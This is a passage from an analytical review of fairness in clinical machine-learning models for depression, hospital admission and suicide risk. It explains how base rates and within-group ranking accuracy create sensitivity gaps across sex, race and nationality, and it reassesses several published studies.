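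The threshold matters as much as the base rates. According to the formula, a UK Biobank model without class weighting and with a threshold of 0.5 would detect 2.4 per cent of female cases and 1.2 per cent of male cases. The gap in sensitivity of about 0.01 would easily meet the fairness criterion that Dang and colleagues use, although the model would miss nearly everyone with depression.

### Why weak predictors widen the gap

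The formula divides the difference between the groups' log-odds by d. When the other inputs are weak predictors of depression, d is small, and the same difference in base rates has a larger effect. The next table varies only the AUC, using the NHANES base rates for women and men and keeping the threshold at 8.74 per cent.

| AUC | Women's sensitivity | Men's sensitivity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
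| 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

The extreme case is a model whose only input is sex. It assigns every woman the average risk for women, which is above the threshold, and every man the average risk for men, which is below it. The model flags all women and no men, so its sensitivity is 1 for women and 0 for men. As inputs improve, predicted risks vary more within each sex, and sex has less effect on who reaches the threshold.

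This helps to explain why the gap was so much larger in LONGSCAN than in NHANES, although the ratio of the women's base rate to the men's was similar (1.86 in LONGSCAN and 1.68 in NHANES). With UK Biobank's AUC of 0.80, the LONGSCAN model would have a calculated gap of 0.24 instead of 0.58. This also supports Dang and colleagues' advice to collect more risk factors, as long as they improve the ranking within each sex.

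Better predictors narrow the gap slowly, however. In NHANES, a model would need an AUC of about 0.91 among men to match its sensitivity among women at an AUC of 0.79. A calibrated model can therefore have equal sensitivity at a shared threshold despite different base rates, but only if it ranks people much more accurately within the group with the lower base rate.

### How group membership affects the score

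The simplest way is for the model to use sex or ethnicity as an input. Logistic regression can then add a fixed amount to every woman's log-odds, which raises the scores of depressed and healthy women alike.

Removing the input does not always remove the gap. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends on why the base rates differ. The paper analyses models that make the best possible use of their inputs, so its results hold even with unlimited data.

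Suppose first that depression is more common in women, but that depressed women and depressed men have the same distribution of inputs, as do healthy women and healthy men. This might be roughly true if the inputs were symptoms and depression caused the same symptoms in both sexes. A model without sex as an input then gives depressed women and depressed men the same distribution of predicted risks, so its sensitivity is the same for both. But it is poorly calibrated, because it underestimates risk for women and overestimates it for men. Adding sex corrects this by raising women's predicted risks and lowering men's, which makes sensitivity higher for women than for men.

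Now suppose the inputs are causes of depression, such as poverty or trauma, that raise risk equally in both sexes but are more common among women. These inputs explain the whole difference in base rates. A model without sex as an input is calibrated for both sexes but generally has unequal sensitivity. Adding sex doesn't change the predictions, because it gives no information about risk beyond what the other inputs provide.

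In an intermediate case, the inputs do not explain the difference in base rates but do reveal a person's group. If a model can infer from medical history and prescriptions that someone is almost certainly a woman, it can learn the women's base rate without a variable for sex. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the inputs identify the group with near certainty, a model without the group variable behaves almost exactly like one that has it.

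Researchers have to test each dataset to find out which case applies. In US census survey data, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race and ethnicity made little difference to predictions of who earned more than $50,000, but for nearly every group it improved predictions of who had public health insurance. Gaps remained after Dang and colleagues removed the protected attribute, so their results do not fit the first case, in which the gaps would have disappeared.

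### Adding race to a hospital-admission model

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of adding race as an input. Their model does not predict mental illness, but the experiment is unusually well controlled. They trained two neural networks to predict hospital admission, using 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. Both networks used inputs including age, sex, vital signs and the patient's main complaint, but only one also used race. They started with the same weights wherever they shared inputs and were trained on the same data in the same order. The researchers repeated the training 50 times to average out chance differences.

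The hospital admitted 43.4 per cent of White patients, 28.6 per cent of Black patients and 25.0 per cent of Hispanic patients. Adding race to the model barely changed the overall AUC, from 0.838 to 0.839, but it changed which patients the model flagged.

| Group | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
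| Black | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
| Hispanic | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| Asian | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| Other | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.904 | 0.916 |

The sensitivity gap between White and Black patients doubled from 0.11 to 0.22 when race was added as an input. The gap existed before then, so the other inputs must already have accounted for part of it. The model with race missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients whom the hospital later admitted, but it also raised fewer false alarms in these groups, and its accuracy for them rose slightly.

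This is what the base-rate explanation predicts. Under the normal assumption, d equals Φ⁻¹(sensitivity) plus Φ⁻¹(specificity), so we can roughly estimate from the table how well the model with race ranked patients within each group. The implied AUC is 0.82 for White, Black and Hispanic patients. If the threshold was the usual 0.5, the formula gives a sensitivity gap of 0.19 between White and Black patients and 0.25 between White and Hispanic patients. The observed gaps were 0.22 and 0.26. Most of the difference in sensitivity therefore seems to come from differences in admission rates.

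Two further tests by Licoppe and colleagues support this reading. When they duplicated records so that every racial group was the same size, adding race still raised the predicted probabilities for White patients and lowered them for Black and Hispanic patients. When they instead gave the model randomly shuffled race labels, the changes almost disappeared. So the shift came from the race variable, not from the small size of some groups.

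A model can predict admission correctly without assessing need correctly, because the label records what the hospital did. Licoppe and colleagues warn that insurance, income, access to care and clinician bias may all have affected the label. If doctors admitted too few Black patients, a model that reproduces the lower admission rate also reproduces that mistake.

### Other causes of unequal sensitivity

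Petersen and colleagues list other possible causes besides base rates: too little data from a group, missing information that matters more for some groups than for others, noisier inputs or labels, and choices in the algorithm's design. Several of these make the model worse at ranking people within a group, which a difference in base rates alone does not. The table describes the pattern each cause would produce at a threshold near the groups' base rates.

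| Cause of lower sensitivity in a group | AUC in that group | False-positive rate in that group | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower base rate | Similar | Lower | A lower threshold for the group |
| Inputs related differently to the illness | Lower | Often higher | A separate model for the group |
| Too few training cases | Lower, with unstable estimates | Often higher | More people from the group |
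| Missing predictors | Lower, even with plenty of data | Often higher | New inputs that matter for the group |

Inputs can predict an illness less well in one group because its symptoms differ there. If depressed men more often reported irritability and depressed women more often reported sadness, a model that learned mainly from sadness would be worse at ranking men by risk. A model trained on men alone could then do better with the same inputs. If the data included no measure of irritability, neither a separate model nor data from more men would help. More data of the same kind can solve only one of these problems, too few cases, so retraining the model on increasingly large samples would help to identify it.

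Depression models do rank people more accurately in some groups than in others. Petersen and colleagues used a national registry to predict diagnosed major depression from demographic information, with about 240,000 people for training and about the same number for validation and testing. AUCs ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across groups, even though every group had at least 2,000 people in the test data. With the threshold at each group's own base rate, the formula gives sensitivities of 0.57 and 0.68 for these two AUCs. This 0.11 difference, which is not due to base rates, is as large as the sex gap in UK Biobank.

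Worse ranking in men probably does not explain the sex gap in NHANES on its own. If women and men had the same base rate and women had an AUC of 0.79, men's AUC would have to be about 0.57 to produce a gap of 0.167. Men would then also have a higher false-positive rate than women, at 0.45 against 0.28. But Dang and colleagues found that false-positive rates followed a similar pattern to true-positive rates, which would make them higher in women. A smaller difference in ranking could still have contributed.

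False-positive rates are less informative when the threshold is far above the base rate. As Petersen and colleagues point out, groups that are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of their members reach a high threshold. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 4 per cent, with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.7, and the threshold is 20 per cent. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 18 per cent in the first group and 2 per cent in the second, with false-positive rates of 1.8 and 0.3 per cent. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both lower in the second group, as they would be if its base rate were lower, so only the AUCs show the cause.

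Pfohl and colleagues stress that even an ideal model performs differently in groups whose risk factors are distributed differently. For example, if age is a strong predictor, the AUC will be lower in a group whose members are all about the same age, because age does little to distinguish them. A lower AUC in one group therefore does not prove that the model predicts less well for that group than it could.

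They propose comparing groups after adjusting for such differences. One version reweights the whole population to match the distribution of predicted risk in the group of interest, then compares sensitivity again. If the difference in sensitivity disappears, the distribution of predicted risk accounts for it, as it would in a pure base-rate effect. But the test mainly checks whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group, and a poor model can pass it. For example, a model that assigned every man the base rate for men and every woman the base rate for women would pass, although it could not distinguish depressed men from healthy ones. The adjusted comparison is therefore informative only alongside the AUC within each group.

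## Do other population datasets show the same pattern?

The pattern also appears among the Welsh children in contact with social care, but with the sexes reversed. Boys had both the higher base rate and the higher sensitivity. In a national depression register and in smartphone data, models ranked people less accurately in some groups than in others, which suggests a second cause of unequal sensitivity. There is still little evidence on nationality.

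### Welsh children in contact with social care

In Dang and colleagues' populations, women had the higher base rate wherever the sexes clearly differed. Their results therefore cannot show whether models tend to miss men in particular or whichever sex has the lower recorded rate. Crowley and colleagues' data can test this, because a higher share of boys (21.3 per cent) than girls (18.4 per cent) had a recorded mental-health problem.

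Crowley and colleagues began with 1,113,776 children, of whom 46,744 had contact with social care. Most of the children they excluded were under 10, an age at which the social-care data do not include mental-health problems. This left 26,820 children aged 10 to 17. The models had 158 inputs for each child. The researchers removed psychiatric diagnoses and codes for self-harm from the inputs because these would have revealed the label. The best of the five types of model was gradient boosting, with an AUC of 0.75 (confidence interval 0.73 to 0.78). In this model, being a boy raised a child's predicted risk.

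Crowley and colleagues compared how well gradient boosting and logistic regression models performed for boys and girls. Both models had higher sensitivity and positive predictive value for boys, and higher specificity and negative predictive value for girls.

Different base rates would produce all four these differences. With an AUC of 0.75 for both sexes and a threshold at the overall base rate of 19.8 per cent, the normal-distribution formula gives a sensitivity of 0.72 for boys and 0.65 for girls. It also correctly predicts the direction of the other three differences. If the main problem were that the models ranked girls less accurately, the weighted logistic regression would probably have had lower specificity for girls than for boys, but its specificity was higher for girls.

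Crowley and colleagues call the sex difference slight. They attribute part of it to the higher rate among boys and think other factors, such as model bias, probably contributed. How much each contributed cannot be determined from their data. The comparison used a single test set containing a fifth of the children, with roughly 530 cases of each sex. The margin of error on a gap of 7 percentage points would be about 6 points either way, so a modest additional cause could easily go unnoticed.

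The Welsh result counts against the idea that these models always detect female cases better. It does not mean that they detect depression better in boys than in girls, because the label also covers anxiety, eating disorders, self-harm and other conditions.

### Class weighting and the missed Black children

The formula reproduces the low sensitivity of the gradient boosting model, which had no class weighting. At an AUC of 0.75, an unweighted model with a threshold of 0.5 would detect 19 per cent of cases among boys and 14 per cent among girls, with specificity above 96 per cent for both. This 5-point gap is slightly smaller than the 7 points calculated with weighting, but sensitivity would be a third higher for boys than for girls, compared with a tenth higher with weighting.

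The model with the best AUC detected mental-health problems poorly at the threshold used, and it identified none of the Black children who had one.

This result may partly be due to chance. Nearly 90 per cent of the cohort was White, and Crowley and colleagues say that the small numbers in many ethnic groups make the trends hard to interpret. If a group has ten cases in the test set, a model that detects 16 per cent of cases will miss all ten about one time in six.

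But the missing weights cannot fully explain the difference, because the logistic regression had class weighting and was also less able to identify problems in Black, Asian and mixed-ethnicity children. Crowley and colleagues note that these children already face disadvantages in getting mental-health care, which a tool with this error could make worse.

*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (2026) also found differences in sensitivity that other measures barely showed, using data from All of Us, the US research cohort. It tested two types of model that predict bleeding in people taking SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants. The share of people flagged and the false-positive rate differed little by race or gender, but sensitivity (the true-positive rate) differed much more in several of the cohorts. One possible reason is that bleeding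 is uncommon. If a model flags few people in any group, the first two measures can't differ much, while sensitivity depends on a small number of cases and can vary widely. The outcome is not a mental illness, so the study is only indirect evidence about depression models.

### An apparent exception in UK Biobank

One UK Biobank study reports a higher rate of depression in men than in women, which would conflict with the base rates in Dang and colleagues' study of the same cohort. Bilu, Kalkstein and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting future onset of depression among middle-aged adults with no psychiatric history*, followed 245,036 participants aged 40 to 60 when they joined, of whom 5,345 were diagnosed with depression at least a year later. The article gives the rate as 2.52 per cent for men (3,373 of 133,806) and 1.77 per cent for women (1,972 of 111,230).

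The labels for men and women are probably the wrong way round. The article reports that 54.6 per cent of the sample were men, but UK Biobank samples usually contain more women. Women made up 56.1 per cent of the 36,378 participants in *Violence across the lifespan and its association with depression*, and 67.9 per cent of those with depression. The ratio between the two rates also fits a swap, since the men's rate is 1.42 times the women's in Bilu and colleagues' figures, while the women's rate is 1.41 times the men's in Dang and colleagues' figures.

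This mistake would be easy to make because UK Biobank codes sex as 0 for female and 1 for male. Anyone who assumed the reverse would swap all the figures for women and men.

Bilu and colleagues treat the higher rate in men as real and point to research that found no sex difference in depression in middle age. Their exclusions could also matter, because they left out everyone with an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, which probably removed more women than men. But Dang and colleagues also excluded people who already had depression, and women in their sample still had the higher rate. *Ability to detect depression in ethnic minority groups* points out that UK Biobank volunteers are healthier, more affluent and less ethnically diverse than the country as a whole, so neither set of rates describes the British population.

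The labels also affect how to interpret another result. Bilu and colleagues trained models on one sex and tested them on the other. The results were broadly similar, but somewhat better when the people tested were labelled as women. If the labels are reversed throughout, the models did slightly better on men, so poor ranking of men would be an unlikely explanation for the lower sensitivity that Dang and colleagues found for them. If the labels are correct, or if only the case counts are reversed, slightly worse ranking of men could have contributed to the lower sensitivity.

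### Unequal ranking in a national register

The register study by Petersen and colleagues shows how groups can fare differently even when a model's predicted risks are accurate overall. For each year from 2000 to 2018, the study included everyone aged 15 or over with a diagnosis of major depression and an equal number of people without one. Their gradient boosting model used only demographic information.

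Calibration was very good overall, with a typical error of less than one percentage point, but it was worse in some groups, mostly small ones. Half of the people in the data were cases by design, so the predicted risks apply to an artificial population and are far higher than those in the real one.

Ranking accuracy differed much more across groups, with AUCs from 0.6 to 0.75. Fewer people from groups with low AUCs were among the first selected, because their scores were less extreme.

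When a calibrated model has little information to distinguish members of a group, its predicted risks must all be close to the group's average. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 50 per cent, but the AUC is 0.75 in the first and 0.60 in the second. Under the normal assumption, about two-thirds of the predicted risks lie between 26 and 74 per cent in the first group, and between 41 and 59 per cent in the second. A service with few places that accepts only people with a predicted risk of at least 70 per cent will take hardly anyone from the second group, although depression is equally common in both.

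| Threshold | Sensitivity, AUC 0.75 | Sensitivity, AUC 0.60 | False-positive rate, AUC 0.75 | False-positive rate, AUC 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In these calculated figures, the direction of the gap also depends on the threshold. At the 30 per cent threshold, sensitivity is higher in the group that the model ranks less accurately, but only because it flags almost everyone in that group. Sensitivity can therefore be very high in a group for which the model is almost useless.

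Petersen and colleagues compared each group's share of the people selected with its share of the cases, but did not report sensitivity by group. Their measure includes false alarms, so a group can be well represented among the people selected even if many of its selected members are not depressed.

Part of the variation in AUC may arise because the groups are defined by combinations of characteristics such as age, sex and income. These characteristics then vary little within a group, so a purely demographic model has less information for ranking the people in it.

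### Phone and location data

Smartphone studies suggest that the same behaviour can relate differently to depression in different groups, which could be one reason why a model ranks some groups less accurately. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) analysed 16 weeks of location, phone-use and estimated sleep data from 650 US adults. An observation was positive if the participant scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, an eight-question version of the PHQ-9. The study had deliberately recruited many people with symptoms, and 46 per cent of the observations were positive.

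The best model had an AUC of only 0.55. It did no better than chance for Black participants (0.50) and was slightly worse than chance for people with family incomes below $20,000 (0.46).

Adler and colleagues also found that the model gave women higher scores than men, and Black participants higher scores than White participants, whether or not they were depressed. Although the model did not have sex as an input, a depressed man scored higher than a woman without depression only 52 per cent of the time. Differences in the base rate of depression sometimes matched these patterns, but not always.

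Several behaviours had opposite relationships with depression in different groups:

| Behaviour | Linked to lower risk in | Linked to higher risk in |
|---|---|---|
| More phone use in the morning | People aged 18 to 25 | People aged 65 to 74 |
| More regular daily movement | Employed people | People on disability |
| More time in transit | Insured people | Uninsured people |

A model trained on all groups together mostly learns the relationship that holds for the majority. It can give depressed people in a smaller group lower scores than healthy people in that group. Lowering the threshold for that group would not correct this, because the scores are in the wrong order.

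Adler and colleagues suggest that movement may have different causes in different groups. During the pandemic, when they collected much of the data, more movement among people on low incomes could have meant travelling to essential jobs with a risk of infection.

Some of these comparisons are based on very few people, since the study had only 22 participants aged 65 to 74 and 43 without insurance. The confidence intervals for the AUCs also understate the uncertainty, because they were calculated by repeatedly reshuffling the same 650 people and do not include the variation between samples.

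An earlier and larger study found less evidence of consistent disadvantage. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well*, used location data to predict at least mild depression. The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students but only 0.57 among 5,262 app users across the United States. They also calculated AUCs for nearly 200 groups defined by gender, age, education, ethnicity, sexual orientation, urban or rural residence, or a combination of two of these. Ethnic minorities did not have consistently lower AUCs, and AUC did not depend on group size. Only rural users repeatedly had some of the lowest AUCs.

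Müller and colleagues also trained a separate model for each group, which should have helped if opposite relationships were the main reason for the poor performance. But the average AUC was just 0.52, perhaps partly because each model had less data to learn from. This does not flatly contradict the findings of Adler and colleagues, because most of the reversals they found were between groups defined by income, insurance or employment, and Müller and colleagues did not divide their users in these ways.

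Müller and colleagues' results also suggest that such an app could produce a large base-rate gap. Demographic information alone had an AUC of 0.59, slightly better than location data. If an app combined the two, differences between groups would account for much of the score, which is when the formula gives the largest sensitivity gaps.

### Nationality and immigration

Among the phone studies, the closest evidence on immigrants comes from a US university. In *Illuminating the Unseen*, Zhang, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) tested eight existing depression-detection algorithms on phone and wearable data collected from about 500 students between 2018 and 2021. They compared false-negative rates (the share of cases missed) by immigration status, gender, race, sexual orientation and whether a student was the first in the family to attend college. Immigrants, first-generation students and students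 who were not men had higher depression scores.

Every algorithm's performance differed significantly between at least some groups, but no algorithm was consistently fair or unfair. The results indicate which differences were significant but not their size or direction, so they do not show whether the algorithms caught a larger or smaller share of cases among immigrants, who had the higher depression scores.

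Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is more informative about base rates. They retrained all eight algorithms with each of the five attributes added in turn, and counted the years, out of four, in which false-negative rates differed significantly between groups defined by the added attribute. Of the 40 combinations of algorithm and attribute, the count rose in 20, stayed the same in 19 and fell in one. When they added immigration status, the count rose for four algorithms and fell for none.

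Zhang and colleagues added the attributes to reduce bias, and they highlight the one combination in which the gap disappeared. The full results better fit the base-rate explanation, under which adding an attribute tends to widen the gaps, especially when the other inputs are weak. Nineteen of the 20 increases were in the six weaker algorithms, whose balanced accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.61. The two best algorithms, with balanced accuracy of 0.67 to 0.83, had one increase and one decrease between them.

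Bilu and colleagues trained models on UK Biobank participants born in England and tested them on participants born elsewhere. The rate of later depression was 3.33 per cent among people born in Wales and 1.74 per cent among those born outside the UK and Ireland. The models performed similarly in most groups, and better in the small Irish-born groups. Bilu and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to country of birth and could be used elsewhere without further calibration.

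The second part of that conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They measured AUC and how many cases were among the 5 per cent of people with the highest scores. AUC does not test calibration, and taking the top 5 per cent of each group gives each group its own threshold. Neither measure would reveal a sensitivity gap that different base rates cause when all groups share a threshold.

Such a gap could be large. For a model with an AUC of 0.79 that is calibrated in both groups and has its threshold at the overall rate of 2.18 per cent, the formula gives a sensitivity of 0.83 for people born in Wales and 0.64 for people born outside the UK and Ireland. The real gap could be smaller, because a model trained only on people born in England may not have learned that the rates differ, and would then be miscalibrated in at least one of the groups.

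These figures also suggest that any disadvantage for foreigners depends on the population. Foreign students in Nice had a higher recorded rate of depression than French students, and the model detected a larger share of their cases. In UK Biobank, people born abroad had a lower recorded rate, so the base-rate explanation predicts lower sensitivity for them. But country of birth and immigration status are not the same as nationality, and neither Bilu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared people by nationality. The evidence that sensitivity differs by nationality therefore still comes only from the small group of foreign students in Nice.

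## What do models built from patient records show?

Some models trained on patient records miss more cases in the group with the lower recorded rate, as in the population cohorts. In two studies of postpartum depression, the labels produced opposite racial differences in base rate, and the sensitivity gaps were opposite too. But a difference in base rates cannot explain why one large suicide study found low sensitivity for patients with no recorded race, who had the highest suicide rate of any group. Other suicide studies found little or no gap between racial groups.

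### What a base rate means among patients

Patient records cover only people who reached care, so their base rates depend on who gets there as well as on how common the illness is. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100,000 people and 20 suicides a year. In group A, 10,000 people are in mental-health care, including 12 of the 20 who die. In group B, 5,000 are in care, including 3 of the 20. The suicide rate among patients is therefore 12 per 10,000 in group A and 6 per 10,000 in group B, although the two populations have the same rate overall. A model trained on the patients would estimate group B's risk as half of group A's, so at a shared threshold it would tend to catch a smaller share of group B's suicides.

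If members of one group seek help only when they are severely ill, selection will instead make their base rate higher among patients than in the population.

Sensitivity also means something different here, because it covers only cases among patients. If the model identified 60 per cent of the suicides among patients in each group, it would meet the equal opportunity criterion but identify about 7 of the 20 people who die in group A and about 2 of the 20 in group B. According to Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, 83 per cent of people who die by suicide in the United States received health care in the year before, but half had no mental-health diagnosis. A model that scores only mental-health patients cannot identify people without a diagnosis.

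### Suicide deaths after mental-health visits

Yates Coley and colleagues (2021) analysed 13,980,570 outpatient mental-health visits by 1,433,543 patients to seven US health systems between 2009 and 2017. They used demographic information, diagnoses, prescriptions, use of services and PHQ-9 answers to predict death by suicide within 90 days of a visit. They trained a logistic regression model and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the visits of a random half of the patients. They tested both models on the other half, with the cut-off at the 90th percentile of the scores. Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021) describes this as probably the first study of how such models perform in separate racial and ethnic groups.

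The results in the table are for logistic regression. The words "high" and "poor" are Coley and colleagues' own descriptions.

| Group | Visits in the test data | Visits before a suicide, all data | Suicide rate per 10,000 visits | AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,031,135 | 2,134 | 2.65 | 0.828 | 62.2% |
| Hispanic | 1,664,166 | 392 | 1.18 | High | High |
| Black | 578,508 | 65 | 0.56 | Poor | 10.0% |
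| Asian | 313,011 | 187 | 2.99 | High | High |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 48,025 | 21 | 2.18 | 0.599 | Poor |
| Not recorded | 274,702 | 313 | 5.71 | 0.640 | 27.5% |

The random forest had similar gaps, with a sensitivity of 52.8 per cent for White patients, 29.3 per cent for patients with no recorded race and 6.7 per cent for Black patients.

The figures for Black patients and for American Indian and Alaska Native patients come from very few deaths. The 768 patients who died by suicide had made 3,143 visits, an average of about four each. At that ratio, the 65 visits by Black patients represent about 16 people, half of them in the test data. The two models' sensitivities of 10.0 and 6.7 per cent would match three and two flagged visits out of 30. The 21 visits by American Indian and Alaska Native patients represent perhaps five people, two or three of them in the test data. One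 death more or fewer could change the results for either group considerably.

Base rates could still account for much of the gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients, because the recorded suicide rate was nearly five times as high among White patients. If the model ranked both groups equally well and was calibrated in both, the normal-distribution formula would give a sensitivity of 20 per cent for Black patients at the threshold that gives 62 per cent for White patients. This is within the confidence interval for the observed figure, 0 to 23 per cent. The poor AUC for Black patients suggests that worse ranking also contributed, but that AUC is based on few deaths.

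The same calculation does not match the reported sensitivity for two other groups. Hispanic patients had less than half the suicide rate of White patients, so their sensitivity should have been about 38 per cent, yet Coley and colleagues describe it as high. Patients with no recorded race had the highest suicide rate, so their sensitivity should have been about 80 per cent, even with an AUC of only 0.640, but it was 27.5 per cent. The model must have given these patients scores far below their actual risk, possibly because their records also contain less of their medical history.

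Coley offered a different explanation in a statement in Medical Xpress (2021). She said that current methods maximise performance across the whole population, so accuracy for the largest group, White patients, outweighs accuracy for smaller groups. But the models performed well for Asian patients, who made only about half as many visits as Black patients. The number of visits followed by a suicide fits the results better, with 187 for Asian patients and 65 for Black patients, but it does not explain the low sensitivity for patients with no recorded race, who made 313 such visits.

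In Coley and colleagues' data, American Indian and Alaska Native patients had a lower suicide rate than White patients, which may be an effect of selection. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) notes that suicide rates in these populations consistently exceed those of other US groups. Coley told The Hospitalist that health records reflect unequal access to care, and that models trained on them may rest on the false assumption that past care matches actual need. By then, the US Veterans Health Administration and several large health systems were already using suicide prediction models.

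### Attempts and deaths in the same health systems

A later study allows a comparison of two labels in nearly the same patients. Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023), in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide*, used 25.8 million visits to seven health systems to predict suicide attempts and deaths. To predict deaths, they used a sample of 13,981,418 mental-health specialty visits, under 1,000 more than Coley and colleagues had, from the same years. Because the samples are so similar and Coley also co-authored the later study, its results are not an independent replication.

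The table gives the rates within 90 days of a specialty visit in the data Shortreed and colleagues kept for testing.

| Group | Attempts per 10,000 visits | Deaths per 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 71 | 1.5 |
| Men | 55 | 3.6 |
| White | 71 | 2.7 |
| Hispanic | 62 | 1.4 |
| Asian | 56 | 2.0 |
| Black | 52 | 0.2 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 80 | 1.6 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 61 | 1.6 |

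Women had a higher rate of suicide attempts and men a higher rate of deaths. If base rates determine which sex a model is more sensitive for, a model of attempts should be more sensitive for women and a model of deaths more sensitive for men. Assuming equal AUCs for the sexes and a threshold that flags about 1 per cent of visits, the formula gives sensitivities of 0.20 for women and 0.15 for men for attempts, and 0.08 for women and 0.22 for men for deaths. Shortreed and colleagues compared AUCs between the sexes rather than sensitivities, so this prediction remains untested in their data.

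Their best model of attempts ranked risk slightly more accurately among women (AUC 0.865) than among men (0.843), which would widen the gap in women's favour.

Racial differences in ranking were small when the outcome was a suicide attempt. The same model's AUCs ranged from 0.838 to 0.863 across most racial and ethnic groups, and other models reached 0.844 for the remaining two, American Indian or Alaska Native patients and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients. Attempts are far more common than deaths. In the test data, about 2,000 visits by Black patients were followed by an attempt and perhaps seven by a death. Coley and colleagues may therefore have found poor ranking partly because there were so few deaths, although attempts may also be easier to predict in these groups.

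For deaths, Shortreed and colleagues did not calculate confidence intervals for Black, American Indian or Pacific Islander patients, because too few occurred in these groups. Rates based on such small numbers are unstable. The rate for Black patients was 0.56 per 10,000 visits in Coley and colleagues' full data but about 0.2 in Shortreed and colleagues' test sample, which comes from nearly the same visits.

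### Moving a model to another health system

Haroz and colleagues tested existing models at an Indian Health Service unit in the south-western United States, in a study that the White Mountain Apache Tribe approved. They scored 331,588 visits by 13,761 adults, 94 per cent of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native. One model, which the Mental Health Research Network had trained on primary-care visits in seven health systems, had an AUC of 0.81 for suicide attempts within 90 days (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.85) and 0.86 for deaths. A model from Vanderbilt University had an AUC of 0.68 for attempts, about the same as the 0.66 for the unit's existing screening.

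Health records may therefore still be able to rank American Indian and Alaska Native patients by risk, despite the low AUC for these patients in Coley and colleagues' study. But the study at the Indian Health Service unit had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the models perform differently across groups. Both models were badly calibrated until Haroz and colleagues adjusted the predicted risks to match the observed rates. Without this adjustment, a threshold from the original health systems could have flagged far too many or too few patients.

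They also checked how many cases a model could have caught. Of 388 suicide attempts, 72 per cent followed a visit in the previous 90 days at which staff could have intervened. Only 18 of 36 deaths followed such a visit, so even a perfect model would have missed the other half.

The Network's models transferred less well to Massachusetts. Josselyn and colleagues applied them to 755,322 visits at UMass Memorial Health, 1,141 of which were followed by an attempt. The AUC was 0.67 and the sensitivity 25 per cent in primary care, compared with 0.65 and 3 per cent in mental-health clinics. White patients made about 85 per cent of these visits, a larger share than in the Network's own data. The primary-care model performed better in a mostly American Indian population than in this mostly White one, so racial makeup alone does not determine whether a model works elsewhere. Diagnostic coding and patterns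 of care also differ between health systems.

Josselyn and colleagues then trained new models on either primary-care or specialty visits and tested each model on both. Sensitivity was lower for Black patients than for White patients, and lower for Hispanic patients than for non-Hispanic patients. In three of the four combinations of training and test visits, sensitivity for one sex was less than 70 per cent of that for the other. More women than men attempted suicide in these data, but women also made most of the visits, so the counts alone do not show which sex had the higher base rate.

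The racial comparison is based on very few cases. The test data contained one Black patient with a suicide attempt in the primary-care data and 12 in the mental-health clinic data. With one case, sensitivity can only be 0 or 100 per cent. The lower sensitivity in the clinics could easily be due to chance. It is not explained by a lower base rate, because 12 cases in 6,105 visits is a rate of about 0.20 per cent, slightly above the overall 0.16 per cent.

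### Suicide studies that found little racial difference

In *Considerations for evaluating the practical utility of machine learning in suicide risk*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2025) studied 1,944 people in Maryland who died by suicide between 2017 and 2020. They trained models to distinguish these people from three comparison groups: people who had died in other ways, about 847,000 living hospital patients and about 844,000 living people with commercial insurance. Of the people who died by suicide, 76.9 per cent were men and 76.1 per cent were White, both higher shares than in any comparison group.

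The gradient boosting models had almost no gaps, although base rates this different should produce clear ones. The measure that Kitchen and colleagues call the equal odds difference ranged from −0.032 to 0.020 for sex and from −0.086 to 0.013 for race. They also report no bias by age, although the difference reached −0.203, twice the limit that Dang and colleagues used for a fair model.

The study's design may explain the near-equality by sex and race better than fairness does. When the comparison group was other people who had died, the gradient boosting model's results at a threshold of 0.5 imply a sensitivity of about 6 or 7 per cent. If the fairness test used this threshold, the sensitivities could not differ much. The exceptions that Kitchen and colleagues mention support this explanation, because they occurred in the same comparison, in the models with high sensitivity.

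With living people as the comparison group, 96 per cent of the people with the top 0.1 per cent of scores in the hospital data had died by suicide, although suicides made up only about 0.2 per cent of the data. In Shortreed and colleagues' study, a suicide followed about 0.3 per cent of the visits with the top 1 per cent of scores. Even allowing for the different thresholds, such high precision in the hospital data suggests that the records of people who died may differ from those of living people in a way that reveals the outcome, such as the date on which the records end. Such a difference would identify suicides equally well among men and women.

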